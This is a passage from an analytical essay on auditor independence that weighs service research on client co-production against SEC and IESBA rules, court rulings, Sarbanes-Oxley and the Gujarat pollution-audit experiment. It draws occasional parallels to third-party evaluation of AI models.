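Dela Cruz and colleagues found that trust and reciprocity made joint work easier. They interpret this with social exchange theory, which holds that people who receive a favour feel they should return it. If an employee finds a missing contract late on a Friday, the auditor should return the favour with courtesy and prompt answers, but could also return it by letting a doubtful estimate pass. Dela Cruz and colleagues conclude that co-production requires auditors to balance sceptical judgment against giving up their professional responsibilities. Knechel and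 colleagues had written of a "fine line" between the two. Nobody has yet established where that line is, and interviews are unlikely to settle the question.

*How Auditors' Client Service Affects Managers' Cooperation with Auditor Evidence Requests* (Hatfield, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how clients respond to good service, meaning that auditors communicate clearly and disrupt the client's work as little as possible. According to the American Accounting Association, over 100 experienced finance professionals took part. Those who received better service answered requests faster and provided more evidence, including evidence that contradicted the accounting they preferred. The experienced auditors Hatfield and colleagues spoke to did not readily think of this benefit and saw good service mainly as a commercial matter.

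This is the best evidence for close cooperation, because the extra material included the information that auditors most need and clients least want to give. But it concerns only what the client hands over. *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors’ Willingness to Challenge Management’s Preferred Accounting* (Ricci, 2022) examines how giving good service affects the auditor.

In the experiment described in Ricci's 2017 dissertation, auditors listed things they would do to serve a client well. Ricci varied the standard they compared their lists with, so that some felt they were doing well and others felt they were not. Ricci then asked questions that led them to think of good service either as a sign of how much they cared about satisfying the client (commitment) or as a step toward satisfying the client (progress). Finally, the auditors evaluated a company's inventory, which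 was becoming technologically outdated but management did not want to write down.

With the commitment framing, auditors who believed they were serving the client well were less willing to challenge management. With the progress framing, this difference disappeared. The dissertation had reported that under the progress framing good service made auditors more willing to challenge management, but the published version did not find this. The progress framing may therefore prevent the harm, but there is little reason to expect it to do more.

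Together, the experiments suggest that courtesy gets an auditor better evidence but can also make the auditor less inclined to act on it. Guénin-Paracini and colleagues saw the same conflict in the field, where the methods that secured an audit team's capability could undermine its willingness to enforce the rules. It is unknown which effect is larger, since none of these experiments measured both in the same audit.

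Scepticism can also damage the auditor's relationship with the client. Eutsler, Holderness and colleagues (2019), in *Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will*, asked 137 people who had worked with external auditors to respond to a more or less sceptical one. High scepticism created ill will, which made participants more likely to recommend changing auditors and led them to provide less evidence. Auditors could soften this effect by ingratiating themselves with the client beforehand. In a second experiment, with 183 people, scepticism caused less ill will when the client knew that the evidence did not support its position. Clients with weak evidence may expect hard questions. If so, the resentment comes mainly from clients who think their accounts are sound, and an explanation of why the auditor has to ask could probably win them over.

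Disagreement does not always damage the relationship either. *Auditor-Client Disagreements and Independence* (2014) reports what experienced auditors remembered of their disputes with management. In most of the disputes where the auditor conceded nothing, relations stayed the same or improved. Auditors may prefer to remember the times when standing firm worked, but the finding still gives reason to question the assumption that they must give in to keep a client.

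In *Trust and Professional Skepticism in the Relationship between Auditors and Clients*, Aschauer, Fink and colleagues (2017) call the conflict between trust and scepticism a myth. They surveyed 233 pairs of auditors and clients in Germany. The more an auditor trusted the client's chief executive or finance chief, the more sceptical the client judged that auditor to be. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether trust made auditors less sceptical.

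"Myth" is too strong a word for this evidence. The survey measured scepticism by the client's opinion of the auditor, using a scale that covers six traits, including self-esteem and an understanding of other people. A client could easily see these in an auditor it got on well with. The scale also treats scepticism as neutral open-mindedness. Some researchers think an auditor should instead presume some dishonesty until the evidence shows otherwise, and an earlier experiment that Aschauer and colleagues cite found this attitude more closely related to auditors' judgments. Trust is harder to combine with that kind of scepticism. The survey does show that clients don't see a trusting auditor as easily swayed.

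Knechel and colleagues are probably right that friction is endemic, if this means that the risk is always there. Auditors always need something from the client, so they have a reason to avoid upsetting it. How much independence they lose as a result varies a good deal with how they think about their work, their experience and what the client has to hide.

### Whether more independence can make an audit worse

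The final claim, that maximising independence may lower quality, has the least direct support. One way to increase independence is to rotate audit partners so that nobody leads the same client's audit for too long. Sharma, Tanyi and Litt (2016) studied mandatory partner rotation at US public companies and found significantly higher fees and later audit reports just after a change. The effects were larger for bigger clients and recurred at later rotations. This fits the idea that knowledge of a client is valuable and hard to pass on. But fees and delays don't measure audit quality, and an audit that is slower because a new partner is asking basic questions could well be a better one.

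The experiments by Eutsler and colleagues are more relevant, since a client that provides less evidence may well get a worse audit. But they varied the auditor's scepticism, not independence, and an auditor can be entirely independent without coming across as sceptical.

A more basic difficulty with the claim is that "independence" covers several things. *Examining Audit Relations*, an earlier essay, says auditors cannot be independent in the sense of being autonomous when management pays for the audit, hires and fires them, and is their main contact. Co-production requires only the contact. Auditors have to talk to management because management knows the business, but nothing in the service research requires management to choose them or set their fee. A third party could do both, and the auditor could still spend weeks in the client's offices asking to see contracts.

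The argument that independence has drawbacks therefore applies to rules that limit contact or break up long relationships. It is not a reason to let the assessed company keep hiring and paying its auditor. In AI evaluation, METR already separates payment from contact by refusing developers' money.

### Satisfied clients and correct audits

Herda, Petersen and Fontaine (2014), in *Does client participation in an external audit affect their satisfaction*, tested whether clients who help with an audit are more satisfied with it. They gave 115 financial managers different versions of an audit, varying how much the client took part and how many extra services it received. Managers appeared more satisfied when the client had participated more. They also looked for the self-serving bias that Bendapudi and Leone had reported, but found no evidence of it.

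Herda and colleagues suggest that accounting firms encourage private clients to take part in the audit, with clear expectations, templates and training. This is reasonable advice for a firm that wants to keep its clients. But the experiment covers only a specific situation at privately held companies, which often have few outside investors, so it involves relatively little of the conflict between the client and other users of the audit.

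Client satisfaction is also weak evidence that the auditor got the accounts right. Eutsler and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Behn and others in which clients were less satisfied with more sceptical auditors. *SME clients evaluation of audit quality* (2023), a study of small and medium-sized companies in Thailand, examines how an auditor's rapport and communication style influence the client's rating of the audit's technical quality. A finance chief may be a good judge of whether the auditors were organised and understood the business, but usually has no way of knowing what they missed.

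Interviews have a similar limit. They cannot show how often influence leads to a wrong opinion, because neither the auditor nor an honest client knows about an error that both have overlooked. They are good at revealing how an audit proceeds, and fee data would not have uncovered the controller who steers his former trainees away from certain questions. They can also establish that a form of influence exists, especially when people describe their own part in it. Dela Cruz and colleagues' finding that co-production can help or impair scepticism is valuable evidence of how partners and finance chiefs understand their own work, but the study did not check the accounts.

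Researchers need a check from outside the auditor's relationship with the client to tell whether an audit was correct. They can look for accounts that companies later corrected, use the findings of official inspectors, or give auditors an invented case with a known problem, as Ricci did. Each method measures only part of audit quality. Botha, Jager and colleagues (2025), in *Audit quality from a service perspective*, reviewed the research and found that most studies use indirect measures of one or two aspects of quality, and that only a few test several together. Driskill and colleagues add that audit quality is hard to define objectively because so many parties have an interest in the audit.

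Despite that difficulty, some parties' opinions are more informative than others. If a company has knowingly overstated its profits, an auditor who misses the overstatement will have been quick, pleasant and cheap, and the company will have every reason to be satisfied with the audit.

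## Independence as a duty owed to people other than the client

When an auditor is not independent, the people with reason to complain are the investors and lenders who relied on the audit. The duty of independence exists for their sake, so the company that hires the auditor cannot waive that duty, even if it is happy with the work.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent in fact when the party it assesses does not sway its judgment, and independent in appearance when an informed outsider would have no good reason to doubt that judgment. Either can exist without the other. An auditor who owns shares in the client may still judge its accounts fairly, but investors would be unwise to count on it. Another auditor may have no visible ties to the client but still hold back criticism to avoid an argument.

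The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, requires auditors to be independent in both fact and appearance. Under Rule 2-01, the SEC (2021) will not recognise an accountant as independent if the accountant is incapable of objective and impartial judgment, or if "a reasonable investor with knowledge of all relevant facts and circumstances" would think so. This hypothetical investor knows far more than a real one, so an accountant should not fail the test only because the public has misunderstood a relationship, or pass only because nobody has heard of it.

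Accountants in many other countries follow the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) or national rules based on it. According to *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, an auditor needs a state of mind free from influence and must also look independent to a "reasonable and informed third party". Neither test depends on the client's opinion of the auditor.

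Regulators care about appearance partly because they cannot inspect an auditor's state of mind, and the auditor may not be able to either. In a speech for the SEC, Cook (1950) said that influences on an accountant are most dangerous when the accountant does not recognise them, and that someone of complete integrity could therefore lack independence. Cook thought that protecting the public from unconscious bias was by far the most important purpose of the SEC's rules. Daoust and Malsch's interviews with former auditors support the view that people can miss their own bias, since most of the interviewees seem to have steered their successors while believing that they were helping. Basing the rules on unconscious bias also makes them easier to accept, because a regulator can forbid a relationship without accusing anybody of dishonesty.

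### Five threats

The IESBA Code sorts the ways an auditor can lose independence into five threats. The SEC starts from four questions about a doubtful relationship, three of which correspond to threats in the Code.

| Threat | Example | Closest SEC question |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest: the auditor stands to gain or lose by the result | The audit firm hopes to sell the client a large consulting project | Does the relationship create a mutual or conflicting interest? |
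| Self-review: the auditor judges work it helped to produce | The firm values the client's factories, then audits accounts that use the valuation | Is the accountant auditing its own work? |
| Advocacy: the auditor promotes the client's position | The firm argues the client's side in a tax dispute | Is the accountant an advocate for the client? |
| Familiarity: closeness makes the auditor too trusting | The lead auditor and the client's controller trained together and are old friends | None |
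| Intimidation: pressure deters the auditor from acting | The finance chief hints that the company will change auditors if the firm insists on a write-down | None |

The SEC's remaining question is whether the accountant ends up acting as the client's manager or employee.

The self-interest threat was once very large. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms* describes an SEC staff study, done before the 2002 reforms, of filings from more than half of the Fortune 1000. On average, these companies paid their auditors $2.69 for other services for every dollar they paid for the audit. This does not prove that any particular audit was wrong. But an audit partner who upset such a client risked losing much more than the audit fee, and a reasonable investor who knew the figures might well have questioned the auditor's independence.

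Co-production most directly increases familiarity and intimidation, the two threats missing from the SEC's questions. People who work together for weeks get to know each other, and a client whose help the auditor needs can put pressure on the auditor by helping less. Both threats are also hard to write rules about. Rule 2-01 is very exact about money, and an audit firm can lose its independence because a member of the audit team owes a client bank more than $10,000 in credit card debt. The rule is also fairly exact about jobs, and generally requires a gap of about a year before someone from the audit team takes a post overseeing the client's financial reporting. It sets no comparable limit on a former auditor in a junior post having dinner with the old team, as one of Daoust and Malsch's Canadian interviewees did. Only the general standard could cover that, and one dinner would be unlikely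 to breach it.

### Finding a flaw and reporting it

Accounting researchers often explain what independence contributes to an audit with a formula from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions. (The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, is greater assurance that the financial reporting is of high quality.) As a product of two probabilities, DeAngelo's definition is:

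audit quality = chance of finding a flaw × chance of reporting it once found

The first factor depends on skill, effort and access to evidence. DeAngelo identified the second with independence.

An auditor that works closely with its client may find more flaws but report a smaller share of them, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that a distant auditor, with minimal client contact, finds 40% of flaws and reports 95% of those, or 38% of all flaws (0.40 × 0.95). A cooperative auditor learns much more from the client and finds 70%, but it is a little reluctant to embarrass people it has got to know and reports only 80% of those, or 56% of all flaws (0.70 × 0.80). The cooperative auditor is less independent but reports more flaws overall, and this remains true as long as it reports more than about 54% of what it finds (0.38 ÷ 0.70). This is the strongest case for close cooperation,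 and it supports the claim that strict independence can lower audit quality.

But the example assumes that the client's help makes every flaw easier to find. A client may be open about minor flaws and steer the auditor away from serious ones. Suppose the cooperative auditor still finds 70% of minor flaws but only 30% of serious ones. Its score for serious flaws is then 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, below the distant auditor's 0.38.

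The damage would be hard to see from outside. If a company has 90 minor flaws and 10 serious ones, each auditor would on average report the following:

| Auditor | Minor flaws reported (of 90) | Serious flaws reported (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 34.2 | 3.8 | 38.0 |
| Cooperative, but steered by the client | 50.4 | 2.4 | 52.8 |

The steered auditor produces a longer list of findings and looks more thorough. But it reports 1.4 fewer serious flaws and 16.2 more minor ones than the distant auditor, so the distant auditor protects better whenever a serious flaw does more than about twelve times the harm of a minor one. An accounting audit could face this trade-off if, for example, a company had dozens of misfiled invoices and one invented customer.

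Even if the steered auditor reported every serious flaw it found, its score would rise only to 0.30, still below 0.38. An auditor who lets the client decide where to look has given up some independence before finding anything, although DeAngelo's formula makes independence look like a matter of what auditors do once they know something. The filtering that Daoust and Malsch described works this way, and the auditor can be entirely honest throughout.

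Nobody knows how close real audits come to any of these numbers. DeAngelo's definition uses the market's estimate. Investors cannot observe either probability and have to infer both from what they know about the auditor and its ties to the client, which is another reason the appearance of independence matters.

### Why the client cannot bargain independence away

Most terms of a service contract are negotiable. A company and its consultants can agree to skip a stage, keep a finding private or work to a lower standard for a lower price, and nobody else has much reason to object. American law does not treat auditor independence as negotiable in this way, and the clearest explanation comes from a dispute about tax papers.

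In 1975 the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), began a routine audit of the oil company Amerada Hess. It found questionable payments of $7,830 from a special account, opened a criminal investigation, and demanded the files of Arthur Young, the accounting firm that audited the company. The files included the firm's notes on whether Amerada had set aside enough money for taxes it might still owe. Such notes are valuable to a tax inspector because they show the weakest points in a company's tax return. Amerada told its auditor not to hand anything over.

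An appeals court protected the notes, reasoning that if the IRS could read them, companies would be less candid with their auditors and audits would suffer. This is close to the argument for co-production, which holds that because the audit depends on the client's openness, the law should protect the relationship that makes the client open.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co* (1984). The appeals court had borrowed from a doctrine that protects lawyers' working papers. Chief Justice Burger rejected the comparison because a lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and has to present the client's case as favourably as possible, whereas an auditor who certifies a company's public reports takes on a public responsibility that goes beyond any employment by the client. The auditor owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors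 and shareholders and to the investing public. Burger called this a "public watchdog" function and said that it demands "total independence from the client at all times".

The Court also answered the worry about candour. An auditor has to establish the facts as far as possible and may not just accept management's word. If management held back information about its taxes, the auditor could not give a clean opinion and would have to issue a qualified opinion (which approves the accounts except for a stated problem), an adverse opinion (which rejects them) or a disclaimer (which declines to give an opinion). Any of these would warn investors, and the Court thought that responsible managers would not take that risk to protect a doubtful tax return.

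This answer is partly a guess about how managers behave. An auditor has to notice that something is missing before it can qualify its opinion, and Eutsler and colleagues later found that clients provide less evidence to auditors they resent. But the threat of a bad opinion does put pressure on public companies, because the law requires them to file audited accounts even if they dislike the auditor's questions. An AI developer that takes part in an evaluation voluntarily can choose to go without one.

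The Court decided only whether the IRS could see the notes. It agreed that encouraging companies to be open with their auditors is in the public interest, but left any different balance to Congress. Still, its account of whom the auditor serves has lasted. In another passage, quoted in an SEC Historical Society document (2000), the Court said that accurate accounts are not enough and that the public must also perceive them as accurate. The SEC (2020) cited the case again when it amended Rule 2-01.

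The detailed limits on auditors' relationships with clients come from SEC Rule 2-01 and from Congress. The rule lists relationships that destroy independence, but the SEC acknowledges that it could not foresee every case, so a general standard based on how a reasonable investor would see the auditor covers the rest. An auditor and client can therefore break the rule even if they design their arrangement to avoid everything on the list. *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), from the Texas society of accountants (TXCPA), notes that the 2020 amendments left the general standard unchanged.

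Congress went further with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron and other accounting scandals. One provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Audit requirements*, bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company while selling it certain other services. The list in the *2019 US Code* includes bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management functions and legal services. Many of these would create a self-review threat, since the firm would be auditing records it kept or values it estimated.

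A client cannot waive the ban. Some companies would gladly have their auditor keep their books, because it already knows the business and would probably charge less than a second firm. But under section 208 of the Act, a firm that provides a banned service to a client may not lawfully issue that client's audit report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies, can grant exemptions case by case, but only where they serve the public interest, and the SEC can review them. The Board can also suspend or revoke a firm's registration and impose fines. The Act's text allows fines of up to $2 million per violation, or $15 million if the firm acted knowingly or recklessly or was repeatedly negligent.

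Section 303 forbids a company's directors and officers, and anyone acting under their direction, to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. FindLaw's *Sarbanes-Oxley Update* reports that the SEC wrote this ban into its rules on false books and records. As Congress worded it, the ban is aimed at people who mean to deceive, so it would be difficult to use against the controller who told his former trainees that they didn't need to look somewhere, if he sincerely believed it.

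The Act also requires some co-production. Under section 302, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have told the auditors about every significant weakness in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, that involves management or others with a significant role in those controls. Service researchers advise providers to encourage such openness by building trust and explaining the benefits, but Congress made it a legal duty, so an auditor should not have to do the client favours to get it.

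These rules allow most ordinary contact between auditor and client. They keep the auditor out of the client's finances and management, and they forbid the client to deceive the auditor. The client can still prepare orderly files, explain its estimates and answer any number of questions.

The IESBA Code gives auditors more discretion than an outright ban. Accountants have to identify threats to their independence, judge how serious they are, and remove them or reduce them with safeguards, such as having someone outside the audit team review the work. An auditor with unconscious bias may underestimate the threats to its own independence. Both approaches have the same purpose, however. The Institute of Financial Accountants' *Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2015), which uses the IESBA method, states that an accountant's responsibility is "not exclusively to satisfy the needs of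 an individual client or ...". The IESBA handbook (2024) has one set of independence standards for audits and reviews and another for other kinds of assurance work, so the profession does not treat the duty as specific to financial statements.

Audit firms do break independence rules. *Auditor Independence* (2024), in the Southern California Law Review, cites a 2021 case in which the SEC charged Ernst & Young, one of the Big Four, three of its current or former partners, and the client's former chief accounting officer. TXCPA complained that the SEC had relaxed details of its rule in 2020 while ignoring extensive evidence that audit firms were not complying well enough with the existing rule.

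The SEC is now reviewing the rules again. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said the Oversight Board should reconsider its ethics rules, which it adopted as a temporary measure more than twenty years ago and which conflict with newer ones. The Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders* reports that Hohl plans to update the SEC's guidance first and might then revisit Rule 2-01, with a proposal in 2027 at the earliest. Ho's *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* reports that he has denied that the aim is to weaken the rules.

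### Where the comparison with other services fails

The law determines what auditors must do, but a service researcher could still ask whether regulators should trust client participation more if it usually improves expert work. The argument against greater trust has four premises.

1. In most expert services, the client's influence tends to improve the work because the client has to live with the result.
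2. People other than the client rely on an audit and bear much of the loss if it is wrong.
3. The client can gain from a wrong result.
4. The people who rely on the audit cannot check it for themselves.

If all four are true, nobody should assume that a client's influence will make an audit more accurate, or take the client's satisfaction as evidence that it was.

The first premise comes from the service research and describes only a tendency. Consulting clients can be foolish or divided, but they at least bear the consequences of their own mistakes.

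The SEC collected a good deal of testimony when it revised its independence rules. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000) cites John Whitehead, a retired chairman of Goldman Sachs, who said that investors have every right to depend absolutely on the integrity of financial statements, and that capital markets will suffer if they cannot. No audit can offer absolute assurance, but someone who buys shares because of overstated profits loses money when the truth comes out, and had no chance to take part in the audit.

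The third premise requires only that clients can gain, not that they usually do. A company may borrow on better terms if its accounts look healthier than they should. Managers can also gain personally at the company's expense. Congress evidently had this in mind when it wrote section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to repay certain bonuses if misconduct leads the company to correct its accounts. The client is therefore less unified than service research tends to assume. The shareholders own the company and want to know the truth, but the auditor works mainly with management.

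The fourth premise separates an audit from many other services that outsiders use. The people who worked in the cold rooms built by the controls firm's customers had not hired the engineer either, and the contractors who had hired him may well have profited from cheaper equipment. But the workers could check the temperature with a thermometer. Investors cannot check the accounts themselves, which is the main reason they need an auditor. They see a short opinion in mostly standard language and none of the evidence behind it.

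The argument needs all of the last three premises. If nobody else relied on the audit, it would be private advice, and the client could have it done however it liked. If the client could never gain from an error, its influence might be clumsy but would not systematically favour one answer. If users could check the result, they would soon stop trusting auditors who gave in to clients.

A software firm can reasonably defer to its customer when they disagree, but an auditor should not defer to management in the same way, because the people who will bear the consequences would have had no say. This doesn't mean that clients should stay out of audits.

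The premises are at least as plausible for AI models. Insurers and hospitals may rely on evaluations they did not commission, a developer about to launch a model gains from a favourable evaluation, and outsiders can do little with a closed-weight model except send it inputs. The resulting duties of AI auditors depend on much newer rules than those for accountants.

### If most clients are honest

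Many clients do want accurate audits. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) found that audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's audit, value accurate opinions highly. The researchers also judged audit opinions to be extraordinarily accurate, and estimated that the market value lost when companies disclose material corrections is about 0.025% of the market's average value per year. A thesis essay by Erinc and Angela Pettinicchio found that companies prefer audit firms that have done better in the Oversight Board's inspections, which is the opposite of what one would expect if clients mostly wanted lenient auditors.

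This is good evidence that the usual client is not trying to deceive anyone, but weaker evidence that auditors would catch one who was. If 97 companies in 100 have sound accounts, an auditor who signed everything unread would be right 97% of the time. The Board's inspectors, who check how auditors did the work and whether they had enough evidence, recently reported a deficiency rate of 46%. Doxey and colleagues present their results as a corrective to the alarm over that figure, and the alarm may be excessive. But the two findings can both be true, because an auditor can reach the right conclusion without gathering enough evidence to support it. The estimate of lost value also leaves out any undiscovered misstatements.

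Honest companies have their own reason to want strict rules on auditor independence. A clean audit opinion helps a company borrow money only because a dishonest company would have trouble getting one. If companies could negotiate their auditor's independence, lenders couldn't tell the honest companies that did so from the dishonest ones, and would have to treat them alike.

Honest clients can also steer an audit. A controller who is certain that the revenue figures are fine will discourage auditors from spending a week on them. Usually the controller is right and the week would have been wasted, but an independent auditor is most useful when the controller is sincerely mistaken.

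### Doctors, lawyers and engineers

Other professionals also have duties to outsiders, and people still think of them as providing a service. Doctors must report certain infectious diseases, and an engineer should refuse to approve an unsafe bridge whatever the client wants. Even lawyers, whom the Supreme Court contrasted with auditors, have some public obligations. Wendel, in *Lawyers as Quasi-Public Actors*, argues that the law governing American lawyers is not purely private, citing, for example, their duty to provide free legal help to people who need it. If service research can apply to these professions, it might also apply to auditors.

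For doctors and lawyers, though, the duty to outsiders limits a job done for patients or clients. A doctor with no duty to report infections would still be treating patients. Wendel notes that disciplinary bodies cannot enforce the duty to give free legal help, and the legal profession still functions. Without the auditor's duty to outsiders, an audit would be a private check on the company's bookkeeping. Companies buy such checks, and they are useful, but investors would have no particular reason to believe them.

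Engineers are a harder case, because an engineer who certifies a bridge does so largely for the people who will drive over it, and they can't check the calculations. All four premises seem to apply, at least if the builder saves money by using less steel. So auditing is probably not unique, and service research is probably a poor guide to certifying bridges too. The distinction is then between kinds of work, and one firm can do both kinds. The research on co-production applies well when an accounting firm advises a company on its computer systems, but much of it is unsafe to follow when the same firm audits a company. This helps explain why Congress allowed accounting firms to do both kinds of work but restricted doing both for the same client.

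### Whether reputation is enough

DeAngelo's own theory offers another reason to worry less about the client's influence. The more clients an audit firm has, the more it stands to lose if people discover that it went easy on one of them, because the others were paying partly for its good name. DeAngelo therefore expected larger firms to provide better audits. The penalty can be severe. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, collapsed in 2002.

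Andersen also shows the weakness of the theory, since the firm had as much to lose as almost any other and this did not save it. One reason may be that a firm does not decide as a unit. A partner whose career depends on one large client may give in to it even when doing so is a terrible risk for the firm.

Reputation also works only if mistakes become known, and the people who rely on audits usually cannot detect them. The preference for better auditors that Erinc and Pettinicchio found is a case of reputation working, but it depends on a public body inspecting the files and publishing the results. This suggests that reputation is a useful addition to outside checks but a poor replacement for them.

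Finally, an audit firm can have different reputations with different people. Investors may know it as strict while finance chiefs know it as easy to work with, and only the finance chiefs work for the companies that award the next contract.

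## What happens when the assessed company chooses and pays

Under the auditee-pays model, the assessed company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants the next contract has a reason to please the company. Reformers often propose that someone else pay. But critics of the model conflate three things that can vary separately: who selects the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone checks the auditor's work. For example, a company could pay a fixed fee to an auditor drawn by lot, or choose its own auditor and have a public fund pay. Under either arrangement, an outside body could repeat some of the auditor's tests.

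Regulators have tried to shift the choice of financial auditor from managers to the board's audit committee, but managers can still have a lot of influence. Vandennieuwenhuysen (2024), in *The Auditor Selection Process*, studied how eight large Dutch companies chose their auditors and found managers heavily involved at every step. The companies drew up scorecards, but used them more to formalise the process than to decide. They saw hardly any difference in quality between the bidders, so they looked for people they expected to work well with, as a company might sensibly do when hiring a consultant.

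### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing all three comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator.

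The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, although the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed qualified members and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Plants under the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. For the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

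The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The plant chooses its auditor | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it has negotiated | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, and 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy in the second |
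| Checking | Very little | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |

The repeat measurements typically took place about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual emissions in both groups.

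One of the pollutants was suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit and 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat measurements, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Auditors had apparently been making up legal readings that were unlikely to attract attention.

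Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particulate readings that auditors reported under the new system were in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on more honest firms signing up.

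The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the average comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking that those readings were real, such as the plants' records of earlier violations. A later summary, J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, puts the fall at 28% for air and water pollutants, which makes it sound more even than it was. (J-PAL is a network of researchers who run randomised trials.)

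The share of plants within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. This fits the regulator's record of threatening closure or cutting off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than one and a half times over the limit, but in over 70% where it was more than ten times over. More honest reporting changed what plants did mainly where someone was likely to act on it. An AI developer whose evaluator reports a problem may face no comparable penalty.

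### Why the experiment cannot identify one cause

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, and their sample was too small to test each one separately. They also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. A plant that picks its own auditor can reward leniency by hiring the auditor again, so repeat measurements would give the auditor only a weak reason to be honest. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the work may still skip the measurements. A well-paid but unsupervised auditor can keep the extra money, or take a bribe on top of it. Separate trials might therefore have found little effect from any single change, despite the large effect of the package.

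Two results give some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants in the usual system, after falling throughout the first year. But the researchers introduced the bonuses for all auditors in the new system at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused the increase. Under the usual system, where plants still chose and paid their auditors, auditors who had recently had a surprise check at one of their plants reported more accurately. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

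Both findings concern incentives and checking, and neither isolates the effect of random assignment or of the central pool. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for independent payment than people who cite it may assume.

Under the reform Gujarat introduced in 2015, software assigns auditors to plants at random, but J-PAL reports that the plants themselves still pay a fixed cost for the audit. Academic auditors recheck the work, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a company gains little influence by paying a fee if it cannot choose the auditor or change the amount. The arrangement still needs testing, since neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports how accurate audits have been under the statewide scheme.

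### Bias on a fixed fee

The Gujarat auditors who made up readings must have known what they were doing, but conflicts of interest may also affect evaluators who mean to be honest. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction", according to which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

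*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors are more likely to approve a company's accounts when they work for that company. In the experiment, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for a potential investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

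The difference is modest, but the experiment did very little to produce it. The cases were hypothetical, and nobody asked the auditors to justify their answers to the imaginary employer. The auditors also had reason to be on guard against bias, because the consent form's title mentioned auditor independence and bias, and they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen after it collapsed.

A second experiment tested whether the way advisers were paid affected their valuations. The 112 participants were recruited through local newspapers and on two campuses, and were not auditors. In groups of four, they played a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each, negotiating over a company that a panel of experts had valued at $14 million. The advisers also gave the experimenter a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to the experts'. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million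 on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a payment linked to the price, and some a small fee with the chance of more from the client afterwards. The type of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations.

The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

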